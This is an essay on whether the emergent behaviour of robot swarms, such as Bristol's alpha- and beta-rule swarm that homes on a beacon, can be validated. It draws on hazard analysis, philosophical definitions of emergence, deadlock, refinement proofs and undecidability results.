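# Emergent behaviour and validation: can behaviour that nobody coded be validated as reliably as a conventional complex system?

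## Robot swarms, emergent behaviour and what validation requires

A robot swarm is a group of many robots, usually identical, that follow local rules with no central controller. Each robot is an agent that acts on what its sensors detect and on messages from nearby robots. Proposed uses include containing oil spills at sea and searching collapsed buildings. In most such designs, no robot's program contains the behaviour the customer wants, such as closing a ring around the oil. That behaviour arises from the robots' interactions with one another and with their surroundings, and researchers call it emergent. When engineers design a conventional complex system, such as a railway signalling network, they instead start from the functions the whole must perform and divide them among specified components.

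In *Towards Dependable Swarms and a New Discipline of Swarm Engineering* (2005), Winfield, Harper and Nembrini argued that a system whose desired behaviour is not coded anywhere should in principle be no harder to validate than a conventional complex system. They were responding to the objection that such a system is inherently unsuitable for high-integrity applications.

### The Bristol wireless swarm

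The recurring example in this debate is a swarm of small wheeled robots from a laboratory in Bristol, whose design Nembrini, Winfield and Melhuish (2002) published in *Minimalist Coherent Swarming of Wireless Networked Autonomous Mobile Robots*. Each robot has a limited-range radio and infrared sensors that detect obstacles at a shorter range. It has no map and cannot measure where its neighbours are. It can tell only whether another robot is too close, within radio range, or out of range.

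*Emergent Swarm Morphology Control of Wireless Networked Mobile Robots*, by Nembrini and Winfield, gives the fullest account. It starts with two robots that drive forward, each broadcasting a message at regular intervals and listening for the other's. A robot that receives nothing turns 180 degrees, and once contact returns, it picks a new heading at random. The pair wanders as if joined by elastic. Both robots have to turn back because they travel at the same speed, so if only one did, it could chase the other for ever.

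With more robots, turning back at every lost contact makes the swarm clump. Under the alpha rule, a robot instead turns back only when its number of neighbours (robots within radio range) falls below a threshold, α, and it turns in a random direction when the number recovers. Without the random turn, the swarm would collapse in on itself, as Winfield, Liu and colleagues explain in *Modelling a Wireless Connected Swarm of Mobile Robots*.

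The alpha rule does not always keep a swarm together. In Nembrini and Winfield's simulations, the swarm stayed in one piece in 85% of runs with 20 robots and 66% of runs with 60. The rule can fail when a single radio link joins two clusters. The robots at either end of the link may have so many neighbours in their own clusters that losing the link does not take either robot's count below α. Neither robot then turns, and the swarm splits in two even though every robot has obeyed the rule.

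The beta rule deals with that case by having each robot broadcast its neighbours' identities along with its own. When a robot loses contact with robot r, it counts how many of its remaining neighbours still have r on their lists. If that number is at or below a fixed threshold, β, the robot turns back. If no loss triggers a turn back and the robot has more neighbours than at the last check, it turns in a random direction.

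Suppose robot A loses contact with B, but two of A's other neighbours, C and D, are still in contact with B. Then s = 2. A turns back if β is 2 but carries on if β is 1, because B is still linked to A's part of the swarm through C and D. If two clusters are joined by a single link, the robots at its ends share no neighbours, so when that link breaks, s = 0 and both robots turn back.

This requires longer messages. If a robot can have at most M neighbours, a message holds at most about M² identities. The size of the robots' bodies limits M, and no message travels further than one hop, so the load on each robot is the same in a swarm of 100 as in one of 10,000. In simulation, a β of 2 was enough to hold the swarm together while it spread out, and connectivity no longer dropped as the swarm grew. Raising β packs the robots closer together.

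The swarm is "together", or coherent, if every break in its overall connectivity lasts less than a set time, C. Nembrini and Winfield set C at ten broadcast intervals and counted any run with a longer break as a failure.

### Moving to a beacon and surrounding it

Suppose each robot now has a light sensor and there is a lamp some distance away. The sensor detects only whether there is light, not which direction it comes from. Robots block the light from one another, so those on the side facing the lamp are lit and most of the others are in shade.

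The program also needs a rule that a robot losing contact with a lit robot always turns back, whatever the value of s, which amounts to setting β to infinity for lit robots. Lit robots therefore bunch up and hardly move, while the shaded ones still roam. The bunch draws the shaded robots in, they spread around it, and some come out on the lamp's side and become lit. Robots now caught inside the bunch fall into shade. This restores the original arrangement with the whole swarm slightly closer to the lamp, and the cycle repeats.

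No line of the program directs a robot to the light, and no single robot could go there by itself because it cannot detect where the light is. The swarm moves slowly, and at best it covered about a twenty-fifth of the distance a lone robot driving straight would have covered in the same time. It moved fastest with around 20 robots. The movement depends on the difference between lit and unlit robots, and nearly every robot is lit in a small swarm while hardly any are in a large one.

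When the swarm reaches the beacon, the robots' attraction to it keeps them close while their avoidance sensors stop them from hitting it or each other, so they surround it. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini show 30 simulated robots doing this in *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, and suggest that the object in the middle could be a chemical or toxic hazard. They count five emergent behaviours: staying together, maintaining a connected radio network, moving to the object, getting round obstacles and enclosing the object.

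In the beacon simulations, the beta rule did not always keep the swarm together, although Winfield and colleagues wrote in the 2008 modelling paper that it completely overcomes the splitting problem. With β at 1, almost every run ended in a broken swarm. With β at 2, swarms of 10 and 20 robots found their way between obstacles, but larger ones tended to split because the pull on the robots already through the gap was stronger than the force holding the swarm together. With β at 3, most swarms were too stiff to get through. When the simulation added 10% noise to every sensor, motor and message at once, the swarm sometimes drifted away from the lamp.

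Physical robots did worse than simulated ones. Nembrini and Winfield ran the beta rule, without the beacon, on up to seven robots in an arena nine metres wide. The group typically broke up after about two minutes and some 35 messages, compared with 1,000 messages in a successful simulated run. The main cause was that all the robots' avoidance sensors used the same infrared frequency, so they triggered one another and made the robots swerve to avoid obstacles that were not there.

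### What engineers must show

Winfield (2015), in *From robot swarms to ethical robots*, a set of lecture slides that includes a later version of the beacon-seeking swarm, asks how anyone can validate overall behaviours that are emergent. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, part of the agency's systems engineering handbook, defines verification as showing that a product meets its written requirements, and validation as showing that it does what people need it to do in the place where they will use it. For the Bristol swarm, checking that no break lasts longer than C is verification, while showing that the swarm can hold an oil slick in a rough sea would be validation. A swarm could pass the first check and fail the second if the requirements left out waves. Writers on swarms use "validate" for both. The 2008 modelling paper, for instance, refers to validating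 an algorithm's correctness, which NASA would call verification.

Engineers also have to state what they are trying to show, and computer science divides the properties of a system into two useful kinds. A liveness property requires that the system eventually does the wanted thing, while a safety property requires that it never does some specified unwanted thing. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave liveness its formal definition, building on a distinction that Leslie Lamport had drawn in 1977. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. If a run violates a safety property, the bad thing happens at an identifiable point and nothing afterwards can undo it. A liveness property can always still be met, because however the run has gone so far, some continuation would bring the good thing about. The paper proves that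 every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

Coherence is formally a safety property, like "no robot ever hits the beacon", because once a break has lasted as long as C the failure is final. It sounds like a liveness property, such as "the swarm eventually surrounds the beacon", because the designers want it.

The distinction between safety and liveness matters for testing because a single trial can refute a safety property, but no finite trial can refute a claim that the swarm will "eventually" surround a beacon. A swarm that has wandered for a million steps might still arrive. Adding a deadline, as in "surrounds the beacon within an hour", turns the claim into a safety property that a trial can refute. To prove a safety property, one shows that some condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. To prove a liveness property, one typically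 shows that some measure of the remaining work keeps shrinking and cannot shrink forever.

Showing that a system never does anything harmful requires first listing the harmful things it might do, which is called hazard analysis. A common tool is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table that lists each way a part can fail and what the failure does to the whole system. For the Bristol swarm, Winfield and colleagues listed six faults that a single robot could suffer: failure of its motors, its radio, its avoidance sensors, its object sensor, its control system, or everything at once. They then worked out how each fault would affect each of the five emergent behaviours, giving thirty cases. For example, a robot with a dead radio drops out of the network and roams on its own. The analysis is quick because the robots are simple and all alike. However, its reliability depends on the list,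 which assumes that faults occur independently and leaves out external disturbances such as radio noise.

Safety engineers distinguish random faults from design errors, which their standards call systematic failures. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Morgan, 2018), a post on an engineers' mailing list, quotes definitions of both. A random hardware failure results from some form of degradation and occurs at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. Better components make random faults rarer, and spare ones help a system survive them, but neither removes a design error, because every copy of the part has it.

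In conventional control systems, design errors are the larger worry. *Out of control* (2003), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analyses 34 incidents involving control systems. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of them, and about three-fifths of the failures were built in before operation began. The sample is small, and the analysis dates from the 1995 edition.

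In the Bristol work, the alpha rule lets a swarm split even though no part has broken, and seven robots dazzle one another's infrared sensors even though every sensor is working as its maker intended. A component test, which checks one robot or sensor by itself, would have passed in both cases. Such errors show up only in a system test, with the whole swarm running.

Most system tests of swarms take place in simulation. According to the 2008 modelling paper, a simulation explores only small parts of the range of possible settings and gives weak, inductive support for an algorithm's correctness. Trials in realistic conditions are still rare. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* reports a 2026 survey of 330 recent papers on swarms and multi-robot systems. Of these papers, 8% included an outdoor experiment and 1% involved flying more than three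 aircraft.

Model checking is another tool that comes up throughout the debate. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) describes it as an automatic and exhaustive search through the states of a model that either confirms a stated property or produces a run that violates it. Its great difficulty is the number of states, since n robots with m states each can have mⁿ states between them. Ten robots with ten states each can have ten billion.

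The second is the safety case. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), UK Ministry of Defence guidance published in ASEMS, defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The safety case must show that the safety requirements were the right ones, and that the system meets them or that something adequate makes up for any it misses.

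## What it means for behaviour not to be explicitly coded

Craig Reynolds's 1987 simulation of flocking birds is a standard example of behaviour that nobody coded. Each bird steers away from neighbours that are too close, turns towards their average heading and moves towards their average position. The birds form a flock, although none of these rules specifies one, and the flock splits to pass an obstacle and then rejoins.

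People who call the flocking emergent may mean that nobody could work it out from the rules, that one has to run the rules to find out, that it surprised them, or that a single bird cannot flock. If nobody could work out the flocking even in principle, analysing or simulating the birds would provide no evidence for validating the flock's behaviour. Under the other meanings, both methods could still provide evidence.

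### Can anyone derive the whole from the parts?

Philosophers call a property of a whole strongly emergent if it arises from the parts but nobody could deduce it from them, even with complete knowledge. David Chalmers holds that consciousness is a clear example, according to *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem* (Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes). In some versions of strong emergence, the whole also acts on its parts with a causal power that does not come from the parts' own activity. Bedau called this "uncomfortably like magic" in *Weak Emergence* (1997), and complained that its defenders kept citing the same few papers, by then some 25 years old, as evidence that science needed it.

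There is little reason to think that robot swarms are strongly emergent. The Bristol swarm drifted towards its lamp in simulations that contained only the robots' rules and a simple model of their surroundings, so the drift follows from the rules and the model. The simulations failed to predict the physical robots' infrared interference only because the model left out a fact about the sensors.

Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. This result applies to ordinary software as much as to swarms, and it does not rule out proving that a particular program stops.

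Bedau's own definition is milder. It applies to a system whose parts change state according to some rule, and to properties of the whole that consist entirely of the states of the parts. Such a property is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, that is, by applying the rule step by step. The external conditions are the starting state, anything that later enters from outside, and the outcome of every chance event.

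Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies unless two or three were. As far as Bedau knew, the only way to find out whether a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino grows for ever was to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Even then, someone has to recognise that every remaining piece can only sit still or repeat itself. Simulation alone cannot establish that something will never happen in an endless run, and safety properties are claims of that kind.

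People can still find reliable regularities in weakly emergent behaviour. Bedau describes running many random starting grids and counting how many soon produce a glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. This gives a simple law for the probability that a random grid will do so. Nembrini and Winfield used the same method when they counted how many simulated swarms stayed in one piece. Such a law holds for the conditions the experimenters sampled. A swarm at sea is also exposed to wind and radio noise that nobody can list beforehand, and Bedau accepts that weakly emergent behaviour in an open system is predictable only "in principle".

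The definition's main weakness is that hardly anyone can show that it applies. Bedau knew of no proof that the R pentomino requires simulation. He maintained that the definition depends on whether a shortcut exists, not on whether anyone has found one, and that without one even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to simulate. Rushby takes the opposite view in his slides *On Emergent Misbehavior*, that weak emergence just reflects the weakness of current theories. An engineer who hasn't found a shortcut can't tell whether none exists or current theory is too weak to reveal it, and can only keep looking. Sometimes a shortcut does exist. For example, counting each robot's neighbours is enough to show why the alpha rule can split a swarm at a single radio link.

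### Novel behaviour that is still deducible

Butterfield (2011) argues in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* that emergence is compatible with deduction. He calls behaviour emergent if it is "novel and robust relative to some appropriate comparison class", usually the system's parts. Behaviour is novel if one cannot define it in terms of the comparison class, and perhaps if it has striking features that the class lacks. It is robust if it stays the same across various choices of that class or assumptions about it.

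A valid deduction adds no content that was not in its premises, so behaviour deduced from a system's parts seems unable to be new. Butterfield answers that the deduction works after one takes a limit, for instance by letting the number of parts grow to infinity. The behaviour in the limit can be new compared with that of any finite system. He concedes that what counts as striking is subjective, and that no fixed rule determines the comparison class or how much variation robustness requires.

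This would help validation, because engineers can prove a behaviour that follows by deduction. But they build swarms of 20 or 200 robots, and a result about infinitely many may not hold at those sizes. The Bristol swarm's speed towards its lamp depended on how many robots it had. A proof in the limit is useful only with some bound on how many robots are enough, such as an emergence threshold.

Ryan (2007), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, instead defines emergence by how much of the system a description must include before the property appears. A description's scope is the set of components and the span of time it covers, and its resolution is the finest difference it can distinguish. A novel emergent property is one that appears in a description of the whole system but not in any description with the same resolution and a narrower scope. For example, a Möbius strip made from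 a ring of triangles has only one side, but removing any triangle leaves a strip with two, so one-sidedness is a novel emergent property of the complete ring.

Secret sharing is a sharper example. It divides a secret into pieces so that any k of them reveal it, but examining only k − 1 gives no information about it. Few engineered systems are this extreme, but the example shows why good results from component tests can be worthless as evidence about the whole system.

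The scope may also extend beyond the machine. Ryan thinks it is a mistake to attribute a key's ability to open a door to the key alone, because that ability belongs to the key and the lock together. Similarly, the Bristol swarm's movement towards the lamp belongs to the robots and the lamp together, since it depends on robots shading one another. On Ryan's account, a system with a central controller can also have an emergent property, provided that the property is not already present in the controller. Systems that engineers design from the top down can therefore have emergent properties too.

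Ryan's account is hard to apply in practice because whether a property counts as emergent depends on what one treats as a component, and nobody can check every way of dividing up a system. Statistical properties also have no sharp boundary. For example, a swarm that stays together in most runs does not suddenly become coherent at some number of robots.

Ryan also argues that nobody can predict with certainty a property that has never existed before. Any theory would have to extrapolate from earlier observations, many extrapolations would fit them, and only an experiment could show which was right. The argument is weaker for programmed robots, because their designers know the rules and can simulate their effects, but it is stronger for anything the designers left out of their model, such as the infrared interference.

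### Emergence in the eye of the observer

Other definitions refer openly to the person watching. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, set three conditions:

- **Design:** the designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components in one language, L1.
- **Observation:** an observer who is fully aware of the design describes the running system's overall behaviour in a language L2.
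- **Surprise:** L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link between the interactions and the behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

The computer scientists Fiona Polack and Susan Stepney base an objection to validating emergent systems on a similar gap between descriptions.

Reynolds's flock passed this test in 1987, but Ronald and colleagues suggest that it may no longer do so because computer graphics has made the technique familiar. The flock could therefore lose the label "emergent" even though its rules and behaviour are unchanged. The test also excludes some behaviour that nobody coded. Luc Steels built a robot that avoided obstacles and sought out walls. Together, these two behaviours made it follow walls at a steady distance, although neither used that distance. Steels called the wall-following emergent, but Ronald and colleagues disagreed because anyone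 who knew the two simpler behaviours could readily deduce the result.

*Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) proposes that any technology that passes the test should trigger a stringent review of testing before a company approves the product. Persistent surprise seems a reasonable warning sign, since it indicates that the designers do not fully understand what they have built. The absence of surprise is much weaker evidence that they do, because overconfident designers are not surprised until something goes wrong.

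Vega and Nowzari (2025) argue in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* that whether behaviour counts as emergent depends on what the observer knows about the system's inner workings, as well as on scope and resolution. Their example is six dots moving in unison round a circle. If the dots are points on one rigid wheel, there is no emergence. If they are separate objects that follow the same outside forces and ignore one another, there is nominal emergence. If they are robots that each turn one way when they detect another robot ahead and the other way when they don't, there is weak emergence. Recordings of the dots' positions would look identical in all three cases.

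In one formal scheme, emergence is nominal when no agent's motion depends on the other agents and weak when it does. It is strong when the whole is irreducible to its parts, which the scheme represents as a setting where objects come into existence and disappear. This definition of "weak" is far broader than Bedau's, since any two machines that respond to each other qualify, even if a simple equation gives their joint behaviour. The strong class is also too broad, because it would include an ordinary web server, which routinely creates and destroys processes.

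The classification is also less subjective than Vega and Nowzari suggest. It depends on how the agents work, so two observers who disagreed about the dots could settle it by reading the robots' code. The example does show that a recording of successful behaviour is incomplete evidence. If one robot in the ring stops, the robot behind it detects something different and turns differently, whereas objects on independent paths carry on. Engineers cannot tell from the recording which will happen.

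### A deadlock between two correct programs

Conventional software also does things that nobody coded. *The Problem with Threads* (Lee, 2006) gives an example involving threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side and share memory. To stop two threads from changing the same data at once, programmers protect the data with a lock. Only one thread can hold a lock at a time, and any other that needs it must wait.

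Two threads can block each other forever even though no line of the program contains an instruction to stop. For example, one thread takes lock A to update a stored value and, while still holding A, needs lock B to notify another part of the program of the change. Meanwhile, a second thread that already holds B needs A to register for such notifications. Each thread now waits for the other, although either would have finished if it had run alone.

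This happened to Lee's own group at Berkeley. The code at the centre of its Ptolemy II software had passed design and code reviews in 2000, and its tests ran every line. According to Lee's slides, the code deadlocked during a demonstration on 26 April 2004, after four years of use. Tests that run every line can still miss many of the orders in which threads can run those lines, since even two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

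Lee also points out that two programs that always give the same results when run alone may behave differently alongside other threads. So replacing a component with an equivalent one can break a working system. Rushby describes a general pattern in which engineers verify that components A and B together deliver one property and that A and C together deliver another, but when all three run, C disturbs the interaction between A and B. He says this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines.

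The deadlock is emergent in Ryan's sense, because the two threads can deadlock together but neither can alone. It is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because a programmer who notices that the threads take the locks in opposite orders can derive it on paper. It surprises people only until they find the cause. In Butterfield's terms it is novel but hardly robust, because it depends on timing. Butterfield's definition fits the behaviour a customer wants better than it fits the rare failures that validators have to find.

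Software engineers already use the word in this way. An article in ACM Queue applies "emergent behavior" to programs with many threads. Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, expects unwanted emergent behaviour to become more common as software grows larger and more interconnected. In *A Program of Work for Understanding Emergent Behavior in Global Grid Systems*, Dabrowski and Mills (2006) define emergent behaviour in networks of computers as coherent system-wide properties that nobody can deduce directly from analysing individual components.

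### A trained neural network

Programmers write the code that runs a neural network, but training sets the weights, the numbers that determine what the code computes. Ronald and Sipper applied the surprise test to networks that recognise handwriting. They judged the behaviour emergent because an observer who knows every weight still cannot fully explain why the network recognises characters that were not in its training data, or predict its output without doing the computation.

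This is not strong emergence, since the weights and the input determine the output exactly. Bedau's definition is harder to apply, because getting one answer takes one short run, but usually nobody knows how to derive the network's performance across all handwriting without a great many runs. Ryan's definition applies easily, because no single weight can recognise a letter.

An engineer can read the rules someone wrote for each bird in the flock, or the instructions someone wrote for each thread in the deadlock, and reason about how they will combine. Nobody wrote the network's weights, however, and reading them does not readily explain the network's behaviour, so validating neural networks is a separate problem.

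Engineers can test behaviour that they can't explain. Ronald and Sipper imagine an engineer who uses simulated evolution to produce an office-cleaning robot. The robot picks up 72% of the rubbish it finds, and the engineer can report that figure but can't explain it in terms of sensors and motors. If the office changes, the engineer has to evolve the robot again on the spot, and the old figure is no longer much use.

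### The sense that the engineering dispute needs

| Sense of "emergent" | Consequence for prediction | Consequence for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Nobody can predict the behaviour from the parts | Only trials of the real system count |
| Weak (Bedau's sense) | Someone has to simulate each step | Repeated runs give frequencies for the conditions sampled |
| Novel and robust | Deduction may work, sometimes only in a limit | Engineers must check that the result holds at the actual size |
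| Surprising | Depends on the observer's understanding | Surprise is a reason to test more |
| Scope-based | Nobody can find the behaviour in one part alone | Tests must include every part and the relevant surroundings |
| Observer-dependent | Depends on knowing the mechanism | Engineers need the design as well as recordings |

The scope-based sense of emergence is the relevant one for the dispute over swarms. In this sense, the behaviour belongs to the parts and their surroundings together, and to no part alone. This is the closest match to what Winfield, Harper and Nembrini meant by behaviour that is not coded anywhere. The deadlock is also emergent in this sense, so this kind of emergence cannot by itself make a swarm harder to validate than conventional software. Someone who thinks swarms are harder has to show a further difference, for example that engineers can find shortcuts for conventional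 systems but have to simulate swarms. Whether a shortcut exists depends on the system and the property in question. Swarms sometimes have them too, since a few lines of reasoning are enough to establish the alpha rule's single-link failure.

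## The objection that emergent behaviour cannot be made dependable

An engineer who wanted to keep swarms out of high-integrity work altogether could argue from five premises:

1. No piece of the program carries the required behaviour, so nobody can trace a requirement to the code that meets it and inspect that code.
2. Correct parts do not guarantee a correct whole.
3. Nobody can list unwanted emergent behaviour beforehand, so nobody can show that it is absent.
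4. There is no shortcut to running the system.
5. Behaviour can change abruptly with the number or density of agents, so test results do not extrapolate.

Winfield, Harper and Nembrini would be wrong if any of these made validation impossible. If they only make it difficult, the dispute is over whether a swarm is harder to validate than a railway signalling network.

### A requirement with no code behind it

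A reviewer of signalling software can take a requirement such as "the signal stays red while a train is in the section", find the lines that implement it and read them. The Bristol swarm's program has no such lines for "surround the beacon". It has lines for counting shared neighbours and turning round, and they could all be as the designer intended even if the swarm never reached the beacon.

The premise is true almost by definition, but an engineer can still trace a requirement to several rules together, plus an explanation of why they produce the behaviour. For the coherence requirement, these are the beta rule and the reasoning about single links between clusters. A reviewer can check that reasoning and then check that the code implements the rule.

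However, reading the code is no longer enough, because the explanation of how it produces the behaviour also needs evidence. The beta rule's explanation was correct but incomplete, and the pull of the beacon still split larger swarms between obstacles. Conventional programs also have some requirements that no line of code implements, such as "the threads never deadlock", but their code directly implements most of what customers ask for.

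### The glider and the cell

In *Emergent Properties Do Not Refine*, Polack and Stepney (2005) argue in detail that refinement, the usual way of building a correct whole from correct parts, fails when the behaviour is emergent. Refinement turns a specification into a program through steps small enough to prove correct.

The engineer writes an abstract model of what the system should do, then a more concrete one, and a "retrieve relation" that matches the states of one to the states of the other. The engineer then proves that the two models start in matching states, that each concrete operation has the same effect as the abstract operation it replaces, and that the outputs agree. If every step matches, every sequence of steps does too, so nobody has to reason about long runs. The method has worked on large industrial projects, including the Mondex smart card, whose developers needed only one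 intermediate model.

Polack and Stepney try it on the glider from the Game of Life. Their specification asks for a small repeated pattern that passes across a region. When two such patterns meet, they must produce a single one that carries on in one of the two original directions. Under the Game of Life's rule (birth with three live neighbours, survival with two or three), a glider goes through the following cycle, where # is a live cell:

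```
start     step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
.#..      ....      ....      ....      ....
..#.      #.#.      ..#.      .#..      ..#.
###.      .##.      #.#.      ..##      ...#
....      .#..      .##.      .##.      .###
```

In the first step, the top cell and the bottom left cell die because each has only one live neighbour. Two dead cells come alive because each has three live neighbours, and the other three live cells survive. A box drawn round the live cells moves down one row in the first step and right one column in the third, and doesn't move in the second or fourth. After the fourth step, the original shape is back, one cell further along the diagonal.

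To refine "the glider moves", the engineer needs a concrete operation that does the same thing. The only one available is the single-cell update, which reads the cell's eight neighbours and sets its state. Cells do not move, and their rule contains no direction, speed or glider. The movement exists only over several steps and an area larger than one cell's neighbourhood. Polack and Stepney conclude that the abstract operation has no concrete counterpart, so a refinement proof has no simple relationship to capture.

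Proving every cell correct also doesn't show that any gliders will appear. The only way to guarantee a glider is to put one of its shapes on the grid by hand, with enough clear space ahead of it, which Polack and Stepney call "rigging" the start. Behaviour also depends on how the cells are laid out. Polack and Stepney cite work in which the same update rule mostly behaved quite differently when moved from a square grid to a Penrose tiling (a pattern of two tile shapes that never repeats).

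All this is a good argument against relying on refinement, but it does not show that the glider is undependable. The diagram above nearly proves that it is dependable. After four steps the same shape reappears one cell along the diagonal, and the rule is the same everywhere and at every step, so the glider will travel for ever on an empty, endless grid. This guarantee follows from the cell's rule without any refinement. The collision requirement is harder to establish, because the result depends on the angle and timing at which the gliders meet, and each case needs its own check.

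Polack and Stepney find it hard to work in the other direction, from a desired glider to a rule and a starting pattern that produce it. They do not treat refinement as the only route to assurance, because they expect the engineering of emergent systems to need probabilistic techniques and structured argument as well. They also admit that classical refinement is "iterated guess-work", and that textbooks adjust the specification to make the refinement neater.

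Refinement has worked for some swarms. Li and Smith (2014), in *A Formal Development Approach for Self-Organising Systems*, apply it to robots that assemble themselves into a given shape. Their first model has a single action, which puts the robots in the target positions if they are not already there. The second fills one vacant position at a time. The third splits this into two actions, one where a robot already in place recruits a neighbour and one where a recruited robot moves into a gap.

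When Li and Smith tried to prove the last step on paper, they found two ways the whole swarm could fail. Robots could keep recruiting forever without any of them moving, so Li and Smith allowed each robot to recruit only once. If no robot started in a target position, none could recruit and the swarm was stuck, so they required at least one robot to start in a target position.

This was an easier case than the Bristol swarm, though. The fuller version of the work, *Formal development of multi-agent systems using MAZE* (Li and Smith, 2016), carries the design down to individual robots that exchange messages, and each recruited robot receives a representation of the target shape. The robots therefore store the required result, whereas nothing in a Bristol robot describes a ring round a beacon. *A stepwise refinement-based development of self-organising multi-agent systems* (Graja, Migeon and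 colleagues, 2016) applies refinement to foraging ants, a more typical swarm. Refinement seems to suit swarms whose task divides into steps that one or two agents can complete, but the glider's movement does not divide that way.

### Hazards that nobody listed

Hazard analysis depends on somebody thinking of the hazard. The Bristol swarm's failure table lists only faults in single robots, so it omits the case where working robots dazzle one another's sensors.

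Edmonds and Bryson (2004), in *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods*, give a general reason to expect such gaps. Designers often do not know the exact conditions in which a system will operate, and a system that can cope with unforeseen circumstances can generally also behave in unforeseen ways. This applies to swarms, which are recommended partly because they adapt.

Engineers can avoid much of this problem by stating hazards as outcomes. The requirement "no two robots collide" covers every collision, whatever led to it. Esparza (2014) formalises the problem in *Keeping a Crowd Safe*. Every agent runs the same finite program, and the engineer marks one state of that program as unsafe. The question is whether, for some number of agents, a run exists that brings at least one of them into that state. An algorithm searches for such a run, so nobody has to imagine how it might happen.

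The Bristol experiments show the advantage of defining failure without reference to its cause. Nembrini and Winfield counted any long break in connectivity as a failure, so their trials with physical robots revealed a cause that the simulation had left out.

However, an algorithm can only find routes to an outcome that exist in the model. If the model leaves out infrared interference, the search cannot find cases where interference breaks up the swarm. Trials with real robots can reveal such cases, but they cover few conditions. Someone also has to decide which outcomes to search for, even if the algorithm can find the causes. Collision, loss of contact and leaving the permitted area are obvious choices, but people might overlook that a tight ring of robots round an oil slick could also keep a rescue boat out.

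Nobody can prove that a list of hazards for a system with emergent behaviour is complete. The same is true of any machine that works in surroundings its designers do not control, and engineers still approve such machines based on the hazards they considered and the trials they ran.

### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if predicting its outcome takes at least as many steps of computation as the process itself. This is close to Bedau's weak emergence, which also requires that there be no shortcut.

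Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, explains reducibility with bacteria that divide once per generation. A program that follows every bacterium makes 2ⁿ − 1 additions to reach generation n, or 1,048,575 for 20 generations. A second program just doubles the population 20 times. A third calculates 2²⁰ directly, without computing the generations in between. The first program is therefore reducible. If a swarm were irreducible, the only way to learn its state after a million steps would be to compute all of them.

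Even then, engineers could simulate the swarm before deploying it, and a fast computer might simulate a day's operation in minutes. But each run covers only one starting arrangement and one sequence of chance events. Without a shortcut, an engineer could never run enough simulations to cover them all.

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested how much this matters when the prediction needs less detail. They used the 256 simplest cellular automata, each a row of cells that are 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a simpler rule that would correctly predict the blocks' values. They found a coarser description for 240 of the 256.

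Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into blocks of three and gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. Three steps of rule 146 then correspond exactly to one step of rule 128 on the blocks. Under rule 128, a block stays at 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1, so any unbroken stretch of 1s shrinks from both ends at a known rate. The fate of the large structures is therefore easy to predict, even if the fine detail is not.

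Nobody had proved rule 146 irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of such a proof for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110, and it rests on that rule's ability to carry out any computation. They describe one of rule 110's coarse versions as trivial because the rule never produces the pattern 01010, though the pattern can be present at the start. This may be trivial as physics, but it has the form of a safety property in engineering. Five cells depend on only seven cells at the previous step, so checking the 128 combinations of those seven proves it. An irreducible system can therefore have safety properties that are easy to prove.

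Tabatabaei Ghomi reaches a similar conclusion by a philosophical route. On each reading of Wolfram's definition that he considers, irreducibility rules out prediction only if prediction must meet a very demanding standard, such as perfect precision or success in every case. The user of an oil-containing swarm needs to know only whether the ring will hold, not where a particular robot will be in an hour. Statistical regularities can be enough to answer that kind of question. For example, Beer's *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* uses the rates at which gliders form, persist and break up in the Game of Life to explain how their density changes over time.

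None of this guarantees that a given swarm has a useful coarse description. Israeli and Goldenfeld could not find one for 16 of the 256 automata, and they did not know whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. A coarse description also leaves out details, including some that are hazards. A model of how densely robots occupy each part of a harbour could predict that the ring will close and still miss two robots colliding inside it.

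### Questions that no procedure can always answer

Theorems about undecidability come closest to proving validation impossible. A question is undecidable if no single procedure gives the right answer in every case. The question an engineer would most like to answer about a swarm is whether a property holds for every number of agents, given the program that every agent runs. Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that this question is undecidable.

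Esparza sketches a proof that starts with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A small program represents one cell of the tape. It stores the cell's symbol, whether the machine's reading head is there and, if so, the machine's state. Copies of this program are arranged in a line, and each exchanges messages with its left and right neighbours. Together, the copies simulate the machine.

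If the machine accepts its input, it has used a finite number of cells, so a line of that many agents will reach the accepting state. If it never accepts, no line of any length will. If the accepting state is defined as unsafe, a procedure that could always determine whether some number of agents reaches an unsafe state could also determine whether any Turing machine accepts its input. Turing's work shows that no procedure can do that.

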